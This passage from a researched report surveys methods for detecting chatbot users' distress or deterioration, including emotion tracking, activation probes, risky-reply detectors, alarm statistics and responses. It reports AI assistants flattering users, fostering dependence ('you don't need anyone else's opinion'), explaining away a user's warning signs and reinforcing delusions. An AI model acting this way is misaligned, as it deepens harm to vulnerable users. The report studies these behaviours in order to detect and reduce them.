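The score is macro-F1, which averages F1 over the three labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. A program that always answered "no change" would score 0 on two labels and at most 1 on the third, for an average of at most 0.33. The best result in the table is 0.40. Training clearly helped the smaller model, but neither model could reliably tell when someone's mood had changed. Because the posts are sensitive, the researchers used only open models they could run on their own servers. The strongest current models might do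 better.

*CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step system built for a research competition on mental health changes. Three language models voted on the writer's dominant state of mind in each post, and a separately trained classifier used the results to find the changes. The system came first in one of the competition's tests of labelling states and fourth in finding changes. The two-step design would suit a chatbot company because the second step could instead use a fixed rule, like those psychotherapists apply to questionnaire scores.

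Other researchers represent the user's state as a hidden variable that changes during the conversation. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) combines the probability of each possible state, given the previous state and what the assistant just did, with the probability that someone in that state would write the user's message. The estimate can then carry over from earlier messages when the latest one contains little information.

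The estimate can also be a structured description. *PsyProbe* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a Korean counselling system that records the user's problem, what led to it, what set it off, what keeps it going, what protects the user and how it affects their life. The system also records errors in the user's thinking, then asks questions to explore these areas. In a study with 27 participants, a certified counsellor judged that it understood the participants' core issues better than simpler versions did. One counsellor's judgement is weak evidence that the record was correct, but a user could check such a record more easily than a score.

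### Emotions in crisis conversations

*EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked emotions through 2,478 conversations from Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. All the texters identified as Black or African American and were discussing grief. Social work researchers read 100 of the conversations and settled on 37 emotion labels, such as hopeless, numbness and longing.

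A small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, then chose one label for each message. It received definitions of the labels but no special training, and ran offline to protect the texters' privacy. The researchers compared its labels with human labels on 493 messages. They also grouped the 37 emotions into broader categories to see how serious its mistakes were.

| Number of categories | Model's accuracy | Random guessing |
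|---|---|---|
| 37 | 36.9% | 3.5% |
| 14 | 64.5% | 20.9% |
| 7 | 66.7% | 27.0% |
| 3 (positive, negative, neutral) | 84.2% | 58.2% |

The model usually recognised whether a message was positive or negative but often chose the wrong emotion. Gong and colleagues prefer to measure how similar in meaning the model's label is to the human one. The model scored 0.97 on this measure, but random guessing scored 0.95, so the high score is weak evidence that the model recognises emotions well.

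Changes between messages are more useful to a monitor than any single label. After a negative message, the texter's next message was also negative 84.1% of the time, so two negative messages in a row are normal in these conversations. If that rate were constant, a run of negative messages would last about six messages on average (1 ÷ 0.159).

Some of this persistence comes from the method. For the main analysis, the model also received the five preceding messages, which made its labels smoother but slightly less accurate on individual messages. The label changed from one message to the next 63.9% of the time with this context and 84.2% of the time without it. A monitor that reads each message alongside earlier ones will show more continuity, whether or not the person's feelings were that steady.

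About 91% of the conversations began negatively and 71% ended positively. The second figure may overstate how many texters felt better, because "gratitude" was a common final label and people also thank volunteers out of politeness. Between start and finish, the conversations followed five patterns of roughly equal frequency, from early recovery to distress that never lifted, so a single average course would describe few of them well. Texters' distress also rose slightly, on average, after a volunteer asked a question. Gong and colleagues suggest that questions invite people to say more about what is wrong. A monitor that treated every rise in distress as the assistant's failure would therefore discourage the assistant from asking questions.

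### Reading the model's internal activity

All these methods work on the text. A company that runs its own language model can also examine what happens inside it. For every word or part of a word that the model processes, it computes thousands of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to estimate something, usually through a weighted sum:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

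Here the h values are the activations, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. A probe adds very little computation, because the model computes its activations anyway.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents a chat window with a live panel that shows the chatbot's inferences about the user's demographics, such as gender, with confidence levels. If the user corrects an entry, the chatbot rewrites its answer. A similar panel for mood would let users see and dispute the estimate, though they might find it unpleasant to look at.

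The most detailed evidence about emotions comes from Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions to get one probe per emotion. The labels therefore came from the story instructions, not from anyone's feelings.

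The probes respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks how to get more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" probe rose sharply, although the user was just as cheerful. This would help a monitor detect a danger that the user hasn't recognised, but it also means the score can reflect how alarming the situation is rather than how the user feels.

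Anthropic's probes mostly measure the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. They do not track anyone's mood over time, though the model can use earlier parts of the conversation when they are relevant. The model has one set of patterns for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's, and it reuses both sets for any two characters. A monitor would therefore have to keep track of who wrote each message and combine the scores over time.

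Sofroniew and colleagues also tried to detect emotions that a speaker was not expressing. They trained a probe on artificial dialogues in which, for instance, a character hid an emotion or talked about something unrelated. Choosing among 15 emotions, the probe was right 76.0% of the time for hidden emotions and 38.6% when the character was discussing a neutral topic, compared with 6.7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores contained little discernible emotion, probably because the probe had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

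*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in probes for 13 user attributes, including education, interaction style and trust in AI, in three small open models. Probes trained on messages that openly stated or hinted at an attribute scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar messages, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.70 on them.

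However, the reference labels for the natural conversations were the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. A score of 0.70 means that the probe often matched what the model had inferred, whether or not the inference was true. The inferences affect how the model behaves. When the researchers altered the activations to change the user's apparent intent, they changed how readily the model answered a harmful request with the same wording.

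Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, also describes in *the shape of stories inside neural networks* how models track emotions as they read simple stories. So there is good evidence that models represent the emotions in a text and infer some things about the user. But showing that a probe can detect vulnerability would require comparing it with a clinician's assessment of real users, and neither Anthropic's study nor Holmov and colleagues' did this.

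### Microsoft's detectors for risky replies

Akpinar and colleagues score the assistant's replies rather than the user's state, because chat records don't capture harm. They chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to psychological harm, can be defined narrowly and can be recognised in a single reply. In four, the assistant claims to have consciousness, human life experience, a body or emotions. In the others, it asks the user to stay for its own sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises unconditional agreement, or helps the user invade someone else's privacy.

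Ordinary conversations contain few such replies, so the team generated prompts intended to provoke them and sent the prompts to several current models, which produced 47,062 usable replies. A language model then judged every reply three times for each behaviour, and the majority verdict became the label. Only 2.7% of the 373,873 labels were positive, partly because each prompt targeted one behaviour and the models often didn't show it.

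The team trained a lightweight classifier on these labels. It takes an embedding of the reply, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and outputs a probability for each behaviour. In the best system, the classifier passes suspicious replies to a language-model judge, and the system flags a reply only if both detect the behaviour. The researchers set the classifier's threshold low enough to pass at least 90% of real cases to the judge.

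| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifier alone | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Language-model judge alone | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Classifier, then judge | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the detector finds. The combined system made 73% fewer calls to the judge than judging everything would have required, and 97.1% fewer on WildChat, a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. This reduction matters for a service that handles millions of replies a day.

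All the human labels came from one annotator, who worked from the same written definitions as the language-model judge. The annotator agreed with the judge on 92.4% of 2,959 labels, but without a second annotator it is unclear how much that agreement depends on one person's interpretation. The final test used about 190 replies, 30% of the 644 that the annotator had labelled, so the results for the rarer behaviours are uncertain. All the detectors were weakest on claims of emotion, which are also among the most frequently flagged behaviours.

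The researchers then ran the system on 6,237 replies from the DelusionEval conversations, which come from the logs of users with delusions. It flagged 14.9% of these replies, compared with 1.5% of those from WildChat. Adler's chart of the Brooks conversation lacked this kind of comparison with ordinary use. The exact ratio is uncertain because the WildChat figures are inconsistent. The judge alone flagged only 0.4% of the WildChat replies, and a system that needs the judge's agreement should not flag more than the judge does. The judge alone flagged 21.5% of the DelusionEval replies, so by either measure risky replies were far more common there than in WildChat.

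The flags also came in clusters. After a reply that tried to keep the user attached to the assistant, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to do the same. For claims of emotion, the figure was 3.6. Akpinar and colleagues see this as support for adding up flags over a conversation. The clustering does show that a flag on one reply helps predict flags on nearby replies, but it doesn't show that the behaviour builds up over time. If some users talk to the assistant as a lover throughout and others never do, flags will cluster even when nothing changes within any conversation. The study also didn't track what happened to the users, so how many flags should cause concern remains unknown.

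### The same conversation under each method

Suppose a warehouse worker called Dean is writing a crime novel with an assistant's help. On Monday, they finish a chapter in which his detective stops drinking. Dean likes the chapter and mentions that nobody else reads his work. The assistant replies that it loves reading his work and that he doesn't need anyone else's opinion. At 4 a.m. on Thursday, he writes "another night of no sleep, living the dream" and asks for a scene in which the detective walks to a bridge and doesn't plan to come home. The assistant writes the scene and asks how Dean is doing, and he answers "fine, thanks".

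Dean may be at risk, or he may just be tired and have a good plot. The results in the table are guesses based on how each method works.

| Method | Source of the labels | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction model | Users' survey answers | Satisfied, since he got both scenes |
| Breakdown detection | Annotators' ratings of each reply | No breakdown |
| Derailment forecasting | Whether an attack followed | Low risk, since nobody is hostile |
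| Moments of change | Annotators reading in date order | A possible switch on Thursday |
| Emotion tracking | Annotators' emotion labels, used for checking | Hopeless at the bridge scene, then neutral or grateful |
| Emotion probe | Stories written to order | Sadness or fear at the bridge scene |
| Reply detectors | A language model's verdicts | Monday's reply flagged for claiming emotions and discouraging human company |

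Only the reply detectors would react to Monday's exchange, and they would give the same result if Dean were well. Only the search for moments of change would compare Thursday with Monday. None of the methods would use the time of the message unless someone added it as an input.

A current language model would probably recognise "living the dream" as sarcasm, because people rarely mean it any other way. Drier remarks are harder to judge, and a model can either miss sarcasm or mistake a sincere remark for it. Kim and colleagues mention comments that seem sarcastic until the writer explains that they were sincere. The user's next message often makes the meaning clear, but waiting for it is a poor policy if the user may be in immediate danger.

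The bridge scene is harder because an emotion label describes the text. Unless the monitor first identifies whose feelings the passage describes, it will count the detective's despair as Dean's. Anthropic's probes come from stories about invented characters and should respond to the detective as readily as to a real person. Fiction can also mislead detectors that read only the assistant's replies. In conversations from the companion app Replika, Microsoft's language-model judge flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming to have a body, and most of those contained role-play narration of the kind users put between asterisks. Ignoring all fiction would also be a mistake, because some people use a character to say what they can't say about themselves.

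"Fine, thanks" contains almost no information about the user's state. Gong and colleagues found that very short messages at the start of a conversation could receive an emotional label because of the messages around them, and left these openers out of their analysis of changes. A hidden-state model can handle a terse user more sensibly. Suppose the monitor already estimates a 30% chance that Dean is struggling, and people write "fine, thanks" equally often whether they are struggling or not. The estimate should then stay at 30%, whereas a system that labels each message separately would record a recovery.

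Errors caused by dialect and culture are harder to notice because they affect some groups more than others. One texter in Gong and colleagues' study, writing in African American Language, described feeling alone, hiding the pain from the children, and having only a son who understood. The model labelled the message hopeful because of the son. Even a correct "hopeful" label can mislead in these conversations, since hope and joy may appear alongside grief. Forecasting models trained on Change My View similarly learn that forum's standard of rudeness.

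A model can have a good average score and still misread messages written in a less common dialect. Gong and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the texts in their collection were written mainly in African American Language. At that rate, their 493 labelled messages would include about 30 such messages, too few to measure how often the model misreads them.

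## Deciding when to raise an alarm

The monitor raises an *alarm* when the evidence that Dean is struggling becomes strong enough to change what the assistant does. A probability, such as a 30% chance that he is struggling, doesn't by itself determine whether to raise one.

Four numbers describe how well a monitor raises alarms. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of real cases it catches. *Positive predictive value*, also called precision, is the share of its alarms that are correct. *Specificity* is the share of people without the problem for whom it raises no alarm. *Lead time* is the time between the alarm and the harm. An alarm three weeks before a suicide attempt and an alarm one minute before it count equally towards sensitivity, but only the first leaves much time to help.

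A company can always catch more cases by lowering the threshold, but it will also get more false alarms. How many more depends mostly on how rare the problem is.

### How common the problem is

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of how often three kinds of trouble appear in ordinary use.

| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
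|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs, while the figure for messages includes implicit ones. The newsletter Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, the percentages meant 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. ChatGPT had passed 1 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, so the same rates would now give 700,000 and 1.5 million.

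To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides defining each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and estimated how much of its traffic matched. It warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change such low figures, and that the three groups overlap, so their figures can't be added together. It did not publish the error rates of its detection system. A system with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag 0.1% of healthy users, more than the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania. The true rate could be much lower than the estimate, or higher if the system misses many cases.

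These figures also don't measure how often people get worse. Someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years can be counted every week without getting any worse, and the man with insomnia might never be counted, even if he gets worse.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated the estimates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a new number of users but no new rates. The main independent figures come from *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (2026), for which McBain, Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to make public. The share was 0.21% when the researchers counted only real, identifiable people seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% when they counted any conversation with mental health content (summarised in epocrates' *Defining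 mental health use of AI*, 2026).

The definition therefore changed the estimate 23-fold, and the classifier's errors add more uncertainty. The classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95% on 370 conversations that people had labelled. If that specificity held for the whole collection, it would wrongly flag about 5% of the irrelevant conversations, which is more than the 4.90% it flagged in total. It probably did better on ordinary chats, but a large part of the broader figure could still be error.

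### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1,500 of a million users have the problem, which is OpenAI's 0.15%. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity catches 1,350 of them and misses 150. It also raises a false alarm for 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Only 12% of its 11,335 alarms are right. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

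The table applies the formula to several base rates, keeping sensitivity at 90%.

| What the monitor looks for | Base rate | Alarms correct at 99% specificity | Alarms correct at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts | 0.05% | 4% | 31% |
| Users with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 6% | 39% |
| Users with signs of suicidal planning | 0.15% | 12% | 57% |
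| A problem that affects one person in ten | 10% | 91% | 99% |

Better sensitivity hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct. If the monitor caught all 1,500 cases in the example, that share would rise only from 12% to 13%. Most of the improvement comes from higher specificity, or from monitoring a group in which the problem is more common.

The last row shows why results from therapy don't carry over. About 20% of the OQ system's warnings are correct among therapy clients, roughly one in ten of whom deteriorate. With a sensitivity of 88%, that implies the system falsely flags more than a third of the clients who don't deteriorate. A monitor no more specific than this would be right less than once in 200 alarms among ordinary users with a base rate of 0.15%.

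A company can raise the share of alarms that are correct from 12% to 92% by checking every alarm a second time, if the second check has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's. The second check would confirm 1,215 of the 1,350 correct alarms and only about 100 of the 9,985 false ones. However, the company would miss another 135 people.

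In practice the mistakes are related, because whatever misled the first detector tends to mislead the second. If one model takes a character's despair for Dean's, another model reading the same scene may well do so too. *aipsy-judge* (2026) had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 judge whether 3,000 items contained a crisis, and they disagreed on only 6.8%. This makes the judgement repeatable, but all three could still be wrong about the same item. Claude also flagged more of the items (16.2%) than Gemini (12.0%) or GPT-5 (10.7%), so a company that switched from GPT-5 to Claude could increase its alarms by about half without meaning to. A second check works best when it uses different evidence, such as a change in the hours at which someone writes, or the user's answer to a question.

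### Long conversations

A monitor that checks every turn gets many chances to be wrong. Suppose it raises a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless turns, which sounds low. The chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless conversation of 100 turns is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

and over 200 turns it is 63%. Company figures for accuracy per message can therefore look excellent while a large share of heavy users receive an alarm they don't need.

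This calculation assumes that each turn is independent, but turns in the same conversation are correlated. A crime novelist's messages look alarming for a whole chapter, and a monitor that misreads someone's dialect will misread it again in the next message. Akpinar and colleagues found the same clustering in the assistant's replies.

A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.5% per turn would raise 500 false alarms over 1,000 harmless conversations of 100 turns each. If the false alarms are independent of each other, about 390 conversations will have at least one. If they come in runs of ten within a conversation, at most 50 will. Clustering therefore means that fewer users get false alarms, but those who do, such as novelists and speakers of less common dialects, get them repeatedly.

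Clustering also makes repeated alarms weaker evidence than they seem. Three alarms would be close to proof if they were independent, but three alarms about the same fictional bridge are little more evidence than one. Missed cases cluster too. A monitor that treats someone's bleak jokes as only jokes will probably miss them every time, however long the conversation lasts. It therefore makes sense to count errors per user over a week or a month of real conversations, rather than per turn.

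### Adding up weak evidence

A threshold on single messages can miss a slow decline. The *cumulative sum* rule handles this better. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for factory inspection, where a machine can drift out of adjustment without producing any obviously bad part. The rule keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the score at turn t, with higher scores meaning worse, and k is an allowance that the rule subtracts at each turn. Scores above k raise the total, S_t, and scores below k lower it, though never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit, h. The table shows six made-up scores with k = 0.4 and h = 0.8.

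| Turn | Score | Score minus k | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.8 | +0.4 | 1.0 (alarm) |

A rule that required a single score of 0.9 would never have fired. A single-turn threshold of 0.65 would have fired one turn earlier, at turn five, but it would also fire on any stray message that scored 0.7. With the cumulative sum, a stray 0.7 adds 0.3, which a couple of ordinary messages cancel.

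Because the total can't fall below zero, good days don't offset later bad ones. Without this floor, the total in the example would have reached only 0.7 by turn six, and there would have been no alarm. For someone who had been cheerful for three months, an alarm without the floor could come weeks late.

A common choice for k is halfway between the average score of people who are well and that of people who have the problem. A company could then run the rule on users it knows to be well, and raise h until the number of false alarms per user per month is tolerable. It could run the same rule on users who did deteriorate to see how long the alarm takes to go off. For chatbot users, x_t should probably be a daily average compared with the person's usual level. Otherwise, the total would have far more chances to climb for someone who writes 300 messages a day than for someone who writes three.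 The failure boundary in therapy also follows people over time, but it compares each score with an expected course and doesn't add up the excess.

Cumulative sums have two weaknesses. They don't correct for scores that are consistently too high or too low. If Dean's bridge chapter scores 0.6 on every turn, the total passes 0.8 on the fifth, even if he is fine. They are also slow in an emergency. A single score can't exceed 1, so with these settings one message can add at most 0.6 to the total. Someone who has been cheerful for weeks and then writes that they have bought pills tonight would not set off an alarm. To catch both a slow decline and an acute crisis, a company has to run two rules, one that adds up evidence and one that reacts to a single message.

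### Measures that penalise delay

Sensitivity and specificity don't reward a detector for being early. The organisers of eRisk, a series of competitions in detecting depression, problem gambling and similar risks from people's posts, needed a measure that did. Programs receive each person's posts in order and can decide at any point that the person is at risk. *Early Risk Detection Error*, or ERDE, which Losada and Crestani proposed in 2016, gives each decision a cost and averages the costs over everyone, so lower is better. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) sets out the version for the first competition, on depression:

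| | Person is depressed | Person is not |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm after k posts | 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k − o)) | 0.129 |
| No alarm | 1 | 0 |

The number o works as a deadline. With o = 5, a correct alarm carries a penalty of 0.12 after three posts, 0.5 after five and 0.99 after ten, when it is worth almost nothing. The organisers set the penalty for a false alarm at the share of depressed people in the test, 52 out of 401.

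These settings produce odd results. With o = 5, a program that never raises an alarm scores 0.130, and a perfect program that reads ten posts before deciding scores 0.129, barely better. A program that declares everyone depressed after one post beats both, with about 0.115. With a deadline of 50 posts, the perfect program would score almost zero, by far the best of the three. The competitions report both deadlines, and later ones added an alternative, the latency-weighted F1. *An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and Gambling Disorder* (2022) describes this measure, which combines ordinary F1 with the median number of posts a program needs before a correct alarm.

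ERDE also measures delay from the first post. This makes sense if the person is already depressed when the program begins to read, but not for Brooks, who started by asking about pi. There was nothing to detect in his first five messages, yet ERDE with a five-post deadline would have given almost no credit for a correct alarm in the second week. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) suggests setting a separate deadline for each person, based on their behaviour. Even the users labelled negative in its data were already at some risk, so the real task was to notice when someone's risk became critical, which is closer to what a chatbot monitor has to do.

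The penalty for waiting can depend on how close a deadline is, rather than on the number of posts. *Open challenges for Machine Learning based Early Decision-Making research* (2022) gives the example 1 ÷ (T − t)^α, where T is the deadline, t is the present time and α controls how steeply the penalty rises. With α = 1 and time in days, the penalty is ten times as high one day before the deadline as it is ten days before. Nobody knows T while a user is deteriorating, but researchers could estimate it afterwards from cases like Brooks's and use it to compare monitors. They could also train a detector to raise alarms early, as *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) does by building ERDE's delay penalty into training.

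### An alert first, then a confirmation

A monitor can have two levels of alarm, one raised early on weak evidence and another raised later on strong evidence. *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this called CRADLE-Dialogue. An *Alert* marks the earliest ambiguous sign that someone may be in crisis, with no label for the kind of crisis. A *Confirm* marks the turn at which the kind of crisis, such as self-harm or domestic violence, becomes explicit.

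The researchers had GPT-5 turn 600 Reddit posts into conversations of about 15 turns with a listener, who might be a friend, a doctor or a teacher. They randomly varied how soon the crisis came out. Four mental health professionals then labelled every turn. Of the 226 conversations with an Alert, 203 also had a Confirm. Of the 417 conversations with a Confirm, about half had no earlier warning, so even a perfect monitor would have had no lead time in those. These proportions partly reflect how the researchers built the test. In real traffic, where crises are rare, far fewer alerts would lead to a confirmed crisis.

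The table gives F1 scores out of 100. "Qwen3, trained" is an open model that the team trained on similar artificial conversations.

| Model | Right label on the right turn | Right label anywhere in the conversation | Explicit crises only, anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 70 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53 | 69 | 74 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49 | 67 | 73 |
| Qwen3, trained | 51 | 69 | 76 |

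*CRADLE BENCH*, an earlier test by an overlapping team (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), used single Reddit posts, and the best model scored 85. The models, labels and texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but finding the moment when a risk appears looks much harder than recognising a risk that someone has written out in full.

The column for the right turn is a strict measure. An Alert raised one turn late gets no credit and also counts as a false alarm, though a delay of one turn would seldom matter to the user. The models are also about a year old. Still, some of their errors were substantial. In the researchers' example, all six models missed the past self-harm implied by a user who wrote "I'm officially 100 days clean today". When another user mentioned cuts under a bandage without giving the cause, most of the models assumed self-harm. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 24.5% of the turns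 where the clinicians had found nothing, and Byun and colleagues warn that so many false alarms would lead people to ignore the system.

The distinction is useful even if models are poor at making it, because an assistant can respond to an alert by finding out more. It could ask the second user what happened to their legs, and the answer would often clarify an ambiguous sign or show that there was nothing to worry about.

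### Matching the threshold to the response

How sure a monitor needs to be depends on what happens next. Let p be the probability that a user has the problem, B the benefit of responding if they do, and C the harm of responding if they don't. Responding is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The values below are invented, and people will disagree about them, but only the ratio of benefit to harm matters.

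| Response | Benefit if right | Harm if wrong | Respond when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask how the user has been sleeping | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Show a crisis line | 30 | 3 | 9% |
| Alert a parent | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Call the police | 100 | 400 | 80% |

At 30%, the assistant should ask Dean about his sleep and perhaps mention a crisis line, but nobody should send the police. The monitor from the million-user example raised about seven false alarms for every correct one. Asking seven people an unnecessary question is worth it to reach one person who is suicidal, but seven unnecessary police visits could do serious harm. But even a gentle question gets worse with repetition, so if a user has said they are writing a novel, the assistant shouldn't ask it every evening.

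The formula works only if the monitor's probabilities are well calibrated. Of the users it gives a 30% probability, about 30% should have the problem. Many classifiers produce scores that look like probabilities but are far too high or too low, so a company would need to correct them against known cases before using the formula.

OpenAI also reserves its more serious responses for stronger evidence. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that in September 2025 ChatGPT directed users who expressed suicidal intent to crisis lines, but that the company, citing privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to the police. The next month, OpenAI told families that it might notify a teenager's parents when both its system and trained reviewers detected possible signs of serious self-harm.

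Human review is a good second check, but it is hard to scale. With a billion users, the monitor in the example would raise over 11 million alarms a week. At five minutes each, checking them would take almost 24,000 people working full time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the messages it had to read. A company with too few reviewers has to raise the threshold or let alarms wait, and alarms lose lead time while they wait.

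In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, published a test of ChatGPT's alerts to parents. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. A message can warrant a hotline number without warranting an alert to a parent, so two alerts out of 251 is not a measure of the system's sensitivity. But the testers also talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert.

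Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations behind them produced alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that alerts depend on accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. A cumulative rule with no separate rule for emergencies would produce this pattern, though OpenAI has not said it uses one. OpenAI disputes the findings and says that linking a parent's account can take several hours, and that it aims to notify parents within an hour once the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours.

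Outsiders can't settle the dispute without OpenAI's error rates. The Youth AI Safety Institute pointed out in August that nobody outside the company knew how often the system failed to send an alert or how long alerts took to arrive. The institute's own test used only sensitive conversations, so it couldn't show how many parents receive an alert about a teenager who is fine.

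## Changing course after an alarm

Once a monitor has raised an alarm, a company can choose from about ten responses. The mildest, such as asking about the user's sleep, change only the assistant's next message. The strongest bring in other people or close the conversation, which is hard to undo if the alarm was false.

### Changing the next reply

The assistant can start by asking users how they are. Anthropic looks for this when it tests Claude on longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. In tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. The score also covers other behavior, such as whether Claude offered help without being overbearing, so it doesn't show how much the questions help. Asking takes little effort, but the user can answer "fine, thanks", as Dean did.

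The assistant can also stop doing whatever is making things worse, such as flattering the user or playing a lover. This is hard because after weeks of flattery, the most natural continuation is more flattery. Anthropic tested whether Claude could change direction by taking real conversations between users and older Claude models and having newer models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. Users had shared these conversations through a feedback button.

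| Model | Responded appropriately (suicide and self-harm) | Corrected course (sycophancy) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | – |

The sycophancy figures probably understate how well the models did, because Anthropic used old conversations without selecting ones that had gone wrong, and some may have needed no correction. Still, the best models usually recovered when someone had mentioned suicide, but usually carried on flattering the user when flattery was the problem, as it was in most of what ChatGPT wrote to Allan Brooks.

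Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushback, which could feel excessive to users. Anthropic reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5, and that model corrected course least often. After weeks of warmth, a user may find a sudden change especially cold.

Newer models reinforce delusions less from the start. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It reported in August 2026 that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for older ones such as GPT-4o. But recent models would still write fiction about suicide when the details suggested the story was about the user.

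Slowing down means writing less, asking one thing at a time and not proposing a next step. Models are not good at calming users this way. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, along with a weighted list of what a good reply to each should do. Three language models then graded the replies of 25 models against these lists. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation, where the best model met 74.6%.

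The test may discourage short replies, however, because longer ones tend to meet more criteria. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and a rough adjustment for length drops it from first place to seventh. Someone in crisis probably wouldn't read a reply that long. Slowing down can also backfire, since a user who needs a practical answer may feel that the assistant is stalling.

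### Naming the pattern, and a score for delusional language

An assistant can tell the user what it has noticed, for example that every conversation this week began after 3 a.m. Telling the user doesn't help if the assistant then explains the pattern away, as ChatGPT did with Brooks's warning signs.

A simulation published in March 2026 suggests that warning the model can prevent this. *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) started with 1,166 Reddit users who posted often in forums about paranoia, hearing voices and similar experiences. For each user, a small language model read five of their old posts and played them in a 34-turn conversation with GPT-5 or a small version of Llama or Qwen. For comparison, the researchers also simulated people from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering.

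They measured each of the simulated user's messages with DelusionScore, which runs from 0 to 1. A program first converts the message into an embedding of 384 numbers, x₁ to x₃₈₄, and then computes

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + … + w₃₈₄x₃₈₄ + b

The researchers set the weights w and the constant b by training on Reddit posts, half of them from the delusion-related forums. The score is therefore an estimate of the probability that a message came from one of those forums, which is only a rough guide to delusion. Two people read and labelled 100 of the posts, and their labels matched the forum in 80 cases. In the published examples, "He got himself a fat paycheck" scores 0.45, slightly more than the 0.42 for an example in which a person imagines a life that feels more real than this one.

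For the intervention, the researchers added the score of the user's latest message to the model's instructions and told it to respond "accordingly". They did not explain the scale. The table shows the average change in score per turn.

| Model | Delusion-related forums | Delusion-related forums, model given the score | Other forums |
|---|---|---|---|
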